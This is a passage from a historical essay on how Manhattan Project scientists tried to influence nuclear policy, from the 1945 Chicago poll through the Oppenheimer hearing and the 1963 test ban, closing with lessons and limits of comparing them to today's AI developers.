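
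Groves also withheld a poll of the Chicago scientists. Only 15% wanted the most effective military use of the bomb, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* reports that the results were nevertheless presented as 87% support for military use, a figure that included the 26% who wanted a demonstration in the United States first.

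Truman may not have known enough to make the decision these scientists were trying to influence. In the interview *Alex Wellerstein on the craft of nuclear history* (Thomas, 2026), the historian said he had found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final strike order. Wellerstein argues that Truman learned only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city and not a military base. If he is right, the Chicago scientists' warnings about the mass killing of civilians contained information the president badly needed. The scientists had that knowledge because they worked on the bomb, but that work also put them under Groves, who could stop them from passing it on.

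### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists were famous and could speak more freely. In October 1945 the administration backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians and allowed prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Many scientists feared the bill would restore military control of their work and ruin physics as an open science. According to Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, the four main project sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

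Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that favored civilian control, and a revised version became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

This campaign is the best evidence from the period that building something gives people influence over it. Legislators wanted to hear from the men who had made the bomb, and would not have given other citizens with the same opinions such an audience. But the advisers with permanent access had not led the campaign. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* notes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer had considered the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. The opposition came largely from less senior scientists who organized in public after their wartime work.

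The scientists were also defending their own profession, and won only part of what they wanted. A spy scandal in February 1946 led Congress to tighten the secrecy rules, and amendments gave the armed forces a formal role in advising the new Atomic Energy Commission. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

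Truman's views may have mattered as much as the campaign. Wellerstein argues that the bombings left him with a deep aversion to atomic weapons and a determination to keep control of them himself. Wellerstein (2025) writes that after the act passed, Truman gave all the bombs to the civilian commission, which shocked the military, and it spent the next year pressing to get them back. If Wellerstein is right, Truman might have insisted on civilian custody without any lobbying by physicists.

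### From the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

The scientists also campaigned for international control. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of their movement, their main arguments were that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no defense against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilization.

Oppenheimer turned these ideas into a detailed plan. Early in 1946 he joined a small board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. The board, which also included executives from Monsanto and General Electric, advised a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Oppenheimer did the most to shape the board's report, which the government published in March.

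The board didn't trust inspectors to catch a country that was secretly diverting uranium from its own plants, so it proposed that an international authority own the mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still use safer reactors. If a country seized a dangerous plant, everyone would know at once and would have perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb. Franck's group had suggested simpler versions of this, including rationing ore and tracking every pound of uranium.

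Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it lacked punishments for violations, so he added them and insisted that no country be able to veto them in the Security Council. The Soviet government refused to give up its veto and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The Americans refused to do that until the controls were working. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

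Oppenheimer influenced the March report, but he couldn't control what Baruch did with it. Baruch's changes may not have decided the outcome, because Stalin was already building a bomb and might well have rejected the original plan.

### The hydrogen bomb and the 1954 hearing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave scientists a permanent place in government, the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee from 1947. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to start a crash program for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

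All eight members at the meeting opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the existing design would work, and they objected to a weapon that had little use except killing huge numbers of civilians. Six of them said the United States should never make it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing the weapon.

Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. Teller and Lawrence had lobbied for the bomb, so officials who wanted it could cite distinguished physicists too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also supported it, as did McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1945. The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review of Wellerstein's book on Truman, attributes the decision to domestic politics and fear that the Soviets would get the weapon first.

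The committee couldn't rally the public as the scientists of 1945 had, because its advice was secret. Hans Bethe, Szilard and two others discussed the weapon on national radio on 26 February, almost four weeks after Truman's decision. Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as chairman of the commission, attacked their remarks, although he had opposed a crash program in internal government discussions. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed both sides in *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950).

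The advice later cost Oppenheimer his position. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, citing his past ties to communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified at the hearing the next spring that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the bomb. The commission agreed, four to one. (The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022.)

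Other scientists could see that the government might punish an adviser for unwelcome advice it had requested. In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), the historian Jessica Wang describes how anticommunist investigations and loyalty checks had been narrowing scientists' political activity since the late 1940s. Some of Szilard's supporters had been punished even earlier. Lists in government files sorted the signers of his petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. The archivist Gene Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

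### Rotblat, Pauling and the test-ban treaty

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and moved into medical physics. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. His departure didn't slow the work, and security officials suspected him of being a Soviet spy.

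Rotblat had more influence later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss disarmament. The chemist Linus Pauling had turned down Oppenheimer's invitation to lead chemistry at Los Alamos, although he did other military research during the war. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

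In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Nobel committee had held over the 1962 Peace Prize, and Pauling received it on the day the treaty took effect. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes the limits on testing as one of the two clearest successes of scientists who tried to restrain nuclear weapons, after their early failures.

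Pauling contributed mostly by making testing unpopular. He told the public that fallout would cause cancer and birth defects, and politicians found it harder to treat tests as a purely military matter. But people were already frightened. An American test in 1954 had spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat and killed a member of its crew, and researchers were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both governments another reason to look for an agreement.

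In 1962 American and Soviet participants in Pugwash proposed verifying a test ban with sealed automatic stations that could detect underground explosions, and the Soviet government took up the idea. The two sides still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. Government advisers had also studied test detection in official talks from 1958 onward. Scientists inside and outside government thus contributed to the treaty, and it is hard to say whether it would have failed without Pugwash or Pauling.

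Pauling and Rotblat did not need to stay in weapons work to contribute. Pauling's reputation came from chemistry, which had won him a Nobel Prize in 1954. Rotblat's months at Los Alamos probably made people more willing to listen to him, though by 1957 any secrets he knew were long out of date. Teller, who was still an insider, told the Senate to reject the test ban treaty, but it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Outsiders also faced retaliation. The State Department refused Pauling a passport for a time in the 1950s, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had helped with his petition. He refused and kept campaigning, with no clearance or official post for the government to take away.

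### Where the comparison with AI holds

People draw opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina describe frequent calls for a similar crash effort to develop AI, while Common Dreams argues that a second such race could be disastrous. An article from NYU's Stern School of Business compares today's AI researchers with atomic scientists who saw the risks but "felt impotent" to limit them.

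A race can keep people building after their original reason has gone. The Chicago scientists wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason to work so fast. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project carried on, and almost nobody left. The same could happen to AI developers who say they must build because of China or careless rivals. If those rivals fell behind or agreed to stop, the developers' staff, customers and half-finished models would still give them reasons to continue. A promise to stop is therefore worth more if it states beforehand what would trigger it.

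The hydrogen bomb decision also shows that having the best-informed adviser may be of little help to an official when another expert recommends what the official already prefers. Governments that want fast AI development can easily find a developer or scientist who agrees.

Other parts of the comparison are much weaker. Ord warns that AI isn't itself a weapon, the world isn't in a total war, and companies rather than governments may lead AI development. The atomic scientists worked for the state and had no product or shareholders, so they had less reason than an AI company to play down the danger. They also had less power, because the Army owned the bombs and no scientist could withhold one. An AI company owns its model and can refuse a contract, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department. It can also hire lobbyists and write to the president without military permission.

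The scientists' public standing peaked after the bomb had killed tens of thousands of people, whereas governments started consulting AI developers before any comparable disaster. This should give the developers a better chance to prevent one, but it also makes their warnings easier to doubt, because they can't point to a demonstration like the bombings of 1945.

Ord thinks the atomic scientists showed great foresight and had some notable successes, but that it isn't obvious they did good on balance. Szilard, for example, helped start the American bomb program to protect the world from Hitler, who turned out not to be close to a bomb, and then failed to stop the United States from using it. Ord still thinks the race against Germany was reasonable, given what the scientists knew. Einstein judged himself more harshly, saying after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans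 would fail.
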